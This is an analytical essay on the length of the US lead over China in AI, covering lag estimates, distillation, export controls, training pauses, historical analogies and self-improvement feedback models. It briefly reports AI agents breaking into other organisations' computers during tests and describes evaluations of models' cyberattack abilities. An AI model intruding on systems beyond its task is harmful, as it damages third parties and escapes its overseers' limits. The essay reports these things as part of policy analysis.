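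CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, so its estimate needs an independent check. Epoch's index provides one. It rates DeepSeek V4 Pro almost exactly level with GPT-5, which was then eight and a half months old. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer Chinese model had a somewhat shorter lag behind American models, of about six months in general ability and four months in hacking.

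*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap between the two countries' models at only about 3 percent, the lowest on record. This is consistent with a lag of six months or more. A small percentage gap can correspond to a long lag in time, as with men's and women's wages in Finland, particularly on tests where every leading model scores above 90 percent.

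A buyer may care more about the percentage than the months. A six-month lead is worth little to the leader on jobs that cheaper models can also do. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, describes an experiment in which seven American and Chinese models built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly. The work cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, $11.91 with the Chinese model Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. One San Francisco company cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model.

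### What release dates leave out

All of these estimates compare the dates on which companies released their models, which may be months after the models first worked. The error depends on who waits longer:

measured lag = true lag + follower's delay − leader's delay.

Published lags probably understate the American lead, because they compare release dates and American companies hold back some of their strongest models. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in August and releases it at once, the release dates are four months apart, but the Chinese company was seven months behind. A published lag would overstate the lead if the follower waited longer than the leader to release its model.

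Two smaller errors make followers look slower than they are. Evaluators may not bring out an unfamiliar model's full abilities, and AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models for this reason. The measurements also miss followers' progress between releases. On Epoch's daily measure, the lag grows until a better open-weight model appears, then drops suddenly.

### How much can change in a few months

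A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when AI is improving quickly. METR, an American research organisation, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times of about 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the recent figure at roughly four months, or about 122 days. For a follower four months behind, steady doubling gives the ratios below, using the formula 2^(t/d), where t is the lag and d is the doubling time.

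| Doubling time | Leader's task length divided by follower's | Follower's task length when the leader's is 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.5 | 6.5 hours |
| 122 days | 2 | 5 hours |
| 89 days | 2.6 | 3.9 hours |

This only illustrates the scale, because the four-month lag comes from Epoch's index and the doubling times come from METR's tasks. A model can be four months behind on the index and further behind on the tasks.

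On a single test, the difference can be much larger. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. On 24 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent, a record at the time, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, 41 days later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra more than doubled that record, scoring 63 percent under the foundation's standard conditions. It scored 99.9 percent when software with features that OpenAI had designed managed its memory, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The higher score partly reflects that software, so 63 percent is the fairer comparison.

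Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, shows that a follower can be closer to the leaders in some areas than in others. According to El Financiero, it practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The evaluators also tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models used about 20 of these flaws to run code of their choice, the most serious kind of attack, while Kimi K3 couldn't do so with any of them.

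Kimi K3 was still ahead of GLM-5.2, which had reached only step 11 of the network attack. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. The leading models had become more reliable at the attack, but Kimi K3 could already complete it occasionally.

### What closes the gaps

Followers in AI learn from published research, people who change employers and the leader's products. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* that China is six to seven months behind the United States now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the Americans so closely. The second figure is much less certain than the first because nobody can observe a China that works alone.

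A follower can save effort just by knowing which approach works. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, more than a year passed before an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3, matched GPT-4. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which worked through problems at length before answering. Only four months later, DeepSeek released R1, the first strong open-weight model of this kind. OpenAI had not published its method, but o1-preview had shown that one existed. R1 did not fully catch up with the leader, so four months is only how long DeepSeek took to follow the idea.

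Followers also benefit from methods that use computing power more efficiently. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took about a seventh as much computation as training GPT-5, although the two models score the same on its index. Epoch's figure for GPT-5 is speculative. DeepSeek surely found some of the savings itself, but a follower can also start with those that others have already found.

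The effect of staff moves is harder to isolate. In the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 models had disappointed, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals for a new laboratory. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored close to the best model of the previous December on Epoch's index, which put Meta about four months behind. Meta was also spending enormously on chips, so the hiring can't explain all of the improvement. China depends less on hiring from abroad than it once did. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that a growing number stay there to work.

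The most disputed way to catch up is to train on a rival's outputs, which researchers call distillation. The follower sends the leader's model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This gives the follower examples of good answers without having to work out how the leader trained its model to produce them.

The security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Graphistry had no proof, and Z.ai did not respond. The claim about Opus 4.8 is doubtful because that model came out only 19 days before GLM-5.2, so it could have contributed to the last stage of training at most. GPT-5.5 had been available for almost eight weeks.

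Distillation may also leave a follower with uneven abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation could explain Kimi K3's poor results in hacking. This is plausible, because a follower can copy only the answers the leader's model will give, and American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks. But Moonshot may have put less effort into this skill.

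### What holds them open

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. It now has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. This advantage has not produced a lead of several years, partly because each further improvement takes several times as much computing power as the last. Even 16 times the computing power is therefore enough for only a few more improvements.

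Nearly all the evidence on how far China lags in AI comes from the years of export controls, so it can't be compared with a period without controls. Chinese companies also got around the controls by buying smuggled chips and renting American ones in data centres elsewhere in Asia.

The government tightened its rules on such rentals in the autumn of 2026, and the results offer a rough test of whether chips matter. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Data centres in the region reportedly had spare computing power. DeepSeek was adapting its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

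American companies were also making distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and several developers now hide the reasoning their models produce before answering. Tom's Hardware estimates that Chinese models could fall nine months behind as a result. Part of the support for this forecast is weak, because the article treats Epoch's figure of six to seven months for hacking as if it covered AI in general.

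The same article reports that the best Chinese model scored 47 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that hurt Chinese models' scores, so the gap can't be compared with earlier ones. The delays at Z.ai are better evidence that the controls were working, but a few months of reports can't show whether the effect will last.

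### Pauses and the room to slow down

In the summer of 2026, the leading American companies interrupted some of their training after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares its newest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models again, with no fixed end date, and promised to resume only when confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

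Two weeks is almost a third of the time that a typical model stays in first place, but only about 7 percent of a seven-month lead over China. A short pause by one company therefore puts it at greater risk from its American rivals than from Chinese ones. The August pause did not delay OpenAI by even two weeks, since GPT-6 Astra set its record on ARC-AGI-3 a few days after the large run restarted. An open-ended pause could erase the whole lead over China if it lasted seven months and China kept going at the same speed.

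In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace but accepted that the size of their lead limits how much democracies can slow down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his argument that if they slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". Amodei therefore wanted to keep the lead as large as possible, to leave more time to make AI safe.

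On current estimates, Amodei's limit would allow the United States to give up six to eight months on its own. To gain an extra year or two, it would need a longer lead or an agreement under which China also slowed down. If ChinaTalk is right that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without help from American work, better security could provide about one year but not two.

A slowdown might also shorten the lead by less than these figures suggest, because the follower would have less to copy. ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American companies kept training as before but waited an extra six months to release each model. This example assumes that China is six and a half months behind.

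| How China keeps up | True lag after the delay | Lag between release dates |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely by learning from released models | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Entirely by its own work | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |

The truth probably lies between these extremes, since delaying a release doesn't stop spies or staff from passing on what they know. At either extreme, the true lead is at least as long as before, although in the second case China would appear to have almost caught up. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or on research methods to shrink the US lead, but probably not eliminate it.

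Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, doubts that any measured lead would make American officials comfortable with slowing down. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks many of them believe China has some advantage that tests don't capture. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". By mid-October Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all supported some form of slowdown, but El Financiero reported that neither the Trump administration nor the Chinese government seemed willing to follow.

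## Where AI differs from aircraft and bombs

The American lead over China in AI is six to eight months, which is about as long as a lead in fighter aircraft during the First World War and far shorter than the American lead in atomic bombs. But AI differs from both technologies in ways that affect how long a lead lasts. For example, a finished model is easier to steal than a bomb, which should shorten leads. The most important difference is that AI can help build better AI, and nobody has measured this effect well.

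### How the choice of races affects the answer

History books cover races between near equals disproportionately, which can greatly distort the average length of a lead. Suppose that a lead lasts three years when an equally strong rival is determined to catch up and 30 years otherwise, and that the two kinds are equally common. The average lead is then 16.5 years. If nine out of ten leads in the history books are three-year leads, the average in the books is only 5.7 years.

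The famous races are still a reasonable guide to the contest between the United States and China, which both have money, engineers and strong reasons to compete. But they are a poor basis for estimating how long a country without an AI industry would need to catch up.

There are also fewer independent cases than there seem to be. For instance, three of Bostrom's six races depended on versions of the same Soviet rocket.

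Writers may also choose a case because it fits what they already think. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, an essay from about 2020, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares AI with early flight and admits that he found the analogy after forming his beliefs. In his comparison, AI research from 1956 onwards corresponds to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, the method behind today's AI, corresponds to the light engine that made powered flight possible. Human-level AI corresponds to reaching the Moon. Aeroplanes improved enormously, but reaching the Moon took rockets, which work on different principles.

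Brooks's analogy illustrates his view but gives no reason to think that human-level AI is like the Moon rather than a faster aeroplane. One reader objected that useful new kinds of AI should keep appearing on the way to human-level AI, whereas there is only empty space on the way to the Moon. If Brooks is right, a lead in today's AI might be worth little once a different technology replaces it, as with France, which led the world in aeroplanes in 1910 but played little part in the race to the Moon.

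### How officials use analogies

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argues that comparisons with earlier crises shaped American officials' decisions to fight in Vietnam in 1965 and were not just used to justify them. The most influential comparison was with Korea, where the United States had saved the south from a communist invasion. The Korean War gave officials reason to think that intervention would work, but also that China might join the war if the United States went too far, which helps explain why President Johnson escalated gradually. George Ball, a senior diplomat, pointed out how different the two countries were and thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide, but he did not persuade his colleagues. Khong found that officials tend to choose analogies for superficial similarities and to keep them even after someone points out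 the differences.

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May had described similar habits in *Thinking in Time* (1986). When a new strain of swine flu appeared in 1976, American officials remembered the pandemic of 1918, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Neustadt and May advised officials to list how a past case resembles and differs from the present one before drawing any lesson from it.

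*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often mention that AI differs from nuclear weapons because it is software, it changes quickly, private companies control it and inspectors would find it hard to monitor. They also note that governments do not agree about AI's dangers as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

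Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful despite these differences. Ideas such as deterrence help people describe the rivalry over AI, and failed policies such as the Baruch Plan serve as warnings. Bold proposals for AI are also easier to raise because statesmen once seriously discussed international control of atomic energy.

A forecast requires a close resemblance between the two cases. The atomic monopoly lasted four years, but to predict the same for a lead in AI, a forecaster has to show that the same things would slow a rival down. Hatz's sample also favours the analogy, since the review included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Even some of those works warn that nuclear history is a single case with a possibly biased record.

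### Stealing the finished product

The Soviet Union stole plans for the atomic bomb but still needed uranium, reactors and factories to build one. A thief who copies a model's trained parameters can run the model the same day on suitable chips. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who see no direct nuclear parallel to the spread of trained parameters. They also point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

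How much a theft shortens a lead depends on what the thief can do with the model. If a follower seven months behind steals the leader's newest model, its lag falls to zero that day. If it can only run the model, the lag is back to seven months after seven months, because the leader has kept improving while the follower's own models have only caught up with the stolen one. If it can use the stolen model to build a better one, it keeps some of the gain. Even then, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies.

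Theft should therefore shorten leads, but the historical evidence is indirect. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Hatz cites, argues from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that an AI project's key ideas would leak even if its security matched that of Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind. Someone who stole a model would avoid most of the delay that uranium caused the Soviet Union, so Ord's argument is stronger for AI models than it was for bombs.

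### Models that outsiders never see

An atomic test leaves radioactive traces, and an aircraft eventually has to fly where people can see it, but a company can finish an AI model and use it only internally. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), asks whether AI could make important scientific discoveries inside a data centre while outsiders noticed almost nothing. Large research programmes used to need thousands of people, which limited their speed and made them easier for rivals to notice.

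Secrecy should lengthen a lead, because rivals cannot train on the answers of a model they can't use and may not know that its abilities are possible. The F-117 was in service for five years before the United States revealed it. But Pruet and colleagues also give a reason to expect shorter leads, which is that a sufficiently capable AI could rediscover a secret algorithm or a trick of weapons physics without any spying. Secrets such as Britain's early work on public-key cryptography might then last months instead of years.

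Both effects are hard to observe because the relevant models and discoveries are secret. Secrecy can also make a rival look stronger than it is, as it did during the missile gap, so a government that can't see its rival's best model may overestimate or underestimate the rival's lead.

### No finish line

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 was a clear event, though people disagreed about what it meant. AI has no comparable single test because it is a general technology with thousands of uses. A country can be ahead in writing software, behind in hacking and even in translation with its rivals. This should shorten leads, because a follower needs to match only the abilities it cares about.

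Pruet and colleagues give the opposing argument that the abilities of leading models have tended to improve together, so the first group to reach one important threshold may be the first to reach many. The Chinese model Kimi K3 fits this only partly, since by some accounts it nearly matched the best American models overall but was well behind them in hacking.

How suddenly AI improves may also affect how a follower responds to being behind. Pruet and colleagues argue that if abilities grow gradually, the follower has little reason to attack the leader's data centres, because a war would harm it more than coming second. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, an attack would look more attractive. They also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few fields and ordinary in the rest. That could make a narrow lead, such as in finding submarines, more dangerous than a broad one.

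### Companies in front

The United States government owned its atomic bombs and paid for the research behind them. Private companies lead in AI, and their spending on it may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country, according to Pruet and colleagues. Private AI investment in the United States was over $100 billion in 2024, while the Defense Department planned to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing in 2025. Early aviation is a closer parallel than the bomb in this respect, since the Wright brothers also ran a private business.

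Commercial competition should shorten leads, because companies sell access to their best models and lose staff to rivals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives scores from a public website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points, and xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of it. The scores work like chess ratings, so voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's (1,481 points) about 53 percent of the time, and to DeepSeek's (1,424 points) about 61 percent of the time. Such votes may miss differences that only show up in harder work.

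Competition among several leading AI companies shortens each company's lead, but not necessarily their country's. If four American companies keep overtaking one another for first place, the United States stays ahead. The government could try to protect that lead by taking control of the companies, but this might reduce the competition that drives their progress.

### AI that does AI research

AI can do part of the research that improves it, which none of the aircraft, radars or bombs in the earlier races could do. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, though, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that almost any technology contributes to its own improvement in some way.

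The companies' own figures suggest that it already does a lot. Press accounts of how much of Anthropic's code its model Claude writes range from 80 percent, in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, to over 90 percent, in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Cunningham and colleagues collect several others:

| Measure | Reported change |
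|---|---|
| Lines of code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day | about 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Self-reported productivity with AI at Anthropic | about 4 times |
| Self-reported productivity with AI in METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing spent on running AI to write code | 100 times as large after six months |

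None of these figures measures how fast AI itself is improving. People can write more code without learning more, and they often misjudge their own productivity. OpenAI's hundredfold rise may have started from a tiny share.

Faster coding also helps less than it might seem to, because other work then takes up most of the time. If a share p of a project becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes

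1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast, a rule known as Amdahl's law. If coding is half the work and becomes eight times as fast, the project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has already run into this, since people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

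Cunningham of METR and colleagues ask whether progress in AI would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. They model a feedback loop in which research improves algorithms, better algorithms produce a more capable AI from the same computing power, and the more capable AI does more research. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of these three steps.

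| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| From research to algorithms | 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year |
| From algorithms to capability | 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index each time efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 |
| From capability to research | about 9 percent more research for each point on the index |

Multiplying the three gives 1 × 6.5 × 0.09, or about 0.6. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.6 percent, which leads to another 0.36 percent, and so on, until the total levels off at about 2.5 percent. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the last and the acceleration would sustain itself. That would require each point on the index to add about 15 percent to research.

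The 9 percent is the weakest number in this calculation because it rests on what engineers report about their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate it. On older data, one more point on the index is worth roughly as much as 15 to 30 percent more AI workers. If running those workers takes a tenth of a company's research budget, each point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to research. For each point to add 15 percent, the company would have to spend at least half its research budget on them. No company has published the share it spends on AI workers, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

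But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. This would more than double the first step and raise the feedback to about 1.2, enough to sustain itself. They conclude that the feedback is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, which is consistent with this conclusion.

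A shortage of chips could also weaken the feedback. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments. AI that suggests ideas faster than chips can test them would soon add little. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, but not at work that matters more to an army or an economy. Its developer could then get far ahead on research tests but gain little military or economic power.

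Outsiders may not notice when the feedback from AI improving AI becomes self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of this feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder, much as epidemiologists calculate how many people each patient infects. In this model, the feedback can start to amplify itself before anyone sees faster progress. Rapid progress can also have other causes, so it doesn't prove that the feedback has become self-sustaining.

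### What the feedback does to a lead

Faster research can make a lead of the same number of months a bigger advantage, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. Whether the lead also grows longer depends on how soon the follower can use the leader's AI. A company that sells its best model to everyone speeds up its rivals' research as well as its own, so companies have a new reason to keep their best models secret and let only their own researchers use them.

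A comment on the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* repeats Kokotajlo's point that leaks and spying would still happen at a human pace. If research moved at 100 times its normal speed, an idea that took a year to leak would be out of date by 100 years of normal research. This argument is good for ideas that pass from person to person but weaker for stolen models, which a thief can copy in far less than a year. A follower could also use AI to spy and to study what it steals.

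### A simulation of lasting dominance

A country's lead in AI might also make it richer, and the money could then extend the lead. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, sets out RAND's model of two competing economic blocs, in a world where AI can do any work that people can. The gaps between them can widen through three kinds of feedback:

- Better AI speeds up the development of still better AI.
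- Wider use of AI provides experience that improves it, and better AI is then used more widely.
- Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use of AI and raises income again.

When hardware is plentiful and the leader's head start is over, two equations describe the first two kinds of feedback:

dx/dt = λ₁ × x + β × z

dz/dt = ρ × x + λ₂ × z.

Here x is the gap in the quality of AI and z is the gap in how widely the blocs use it, both as logarithms. Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so that copying alone would shrink each gap at 20 percent a year. If β and ρ are both 0.1 and the two gaps start equal, both shrink at 10 percent a year. If β and ρ are both 0.3, the gaps instead grow at 10 percent a year, even though the follower copies just as fast.

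Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma tried 4,000 combinations. The table shows how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two start equal, the leader's economy has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to do this.

| Length of the head start | Investment responds quickly | Investment responds slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
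| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Making the head start eight times as long raised the share by only 16 to 20 percentage points. In this model, the strength of the feedback matters more than the length of the initial lead. In about a fifth of the runs, the feedback was too weak to sustain a gap.

These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for each value, with every number in it equally likely, so they are not real-world probabilities. The range for λ₁ runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so in about 62 percent of the runs a lead in quality reinforced itself from the start. The upper limit comes partly from simplifying assumptions, such as that a quarter of the extra speed from automated research would remain as a lasting gap.

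Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had a positive λ₁. If λ₁ had been positive in only a quarter of all runs, with everything else unchanged, the share of runs reaching that gap would have fallen from 51 percent to about 24 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of AI's research feedback at 0.6, which allows a rough check on that range. If two similar countries do not copy each other, the gap between their algorithms reinforces itself only when the feedback is above 1. The estimate would therefore put today's AI among the runs with a negative λ₁, and only about 5 percent of those reached a hundredfold gap. But the estimate is uncertain, and the feedback may be getting stronger.

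The model also leaves out allies, other countries and the possibility that people lose control of AI. It measures income, not military power. In a shorter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma warns that the results are not calibrated forecasts.

Even in the simulation, the median run with self-reinforcing technology took about 10 years to reach the hundredfold gap, and the median run without it took about 14.5. The fastest took about three years. A head start of a few months can lead to dominance in this model, but the follower usually has years to respond.

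Sytsma modeled a policy in which the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware once the leader is five times as rich. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but only 12 percent of those with it. Acting earlier generally worked better than acting more forcefully. The model does not explain how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could impose such restrictions.
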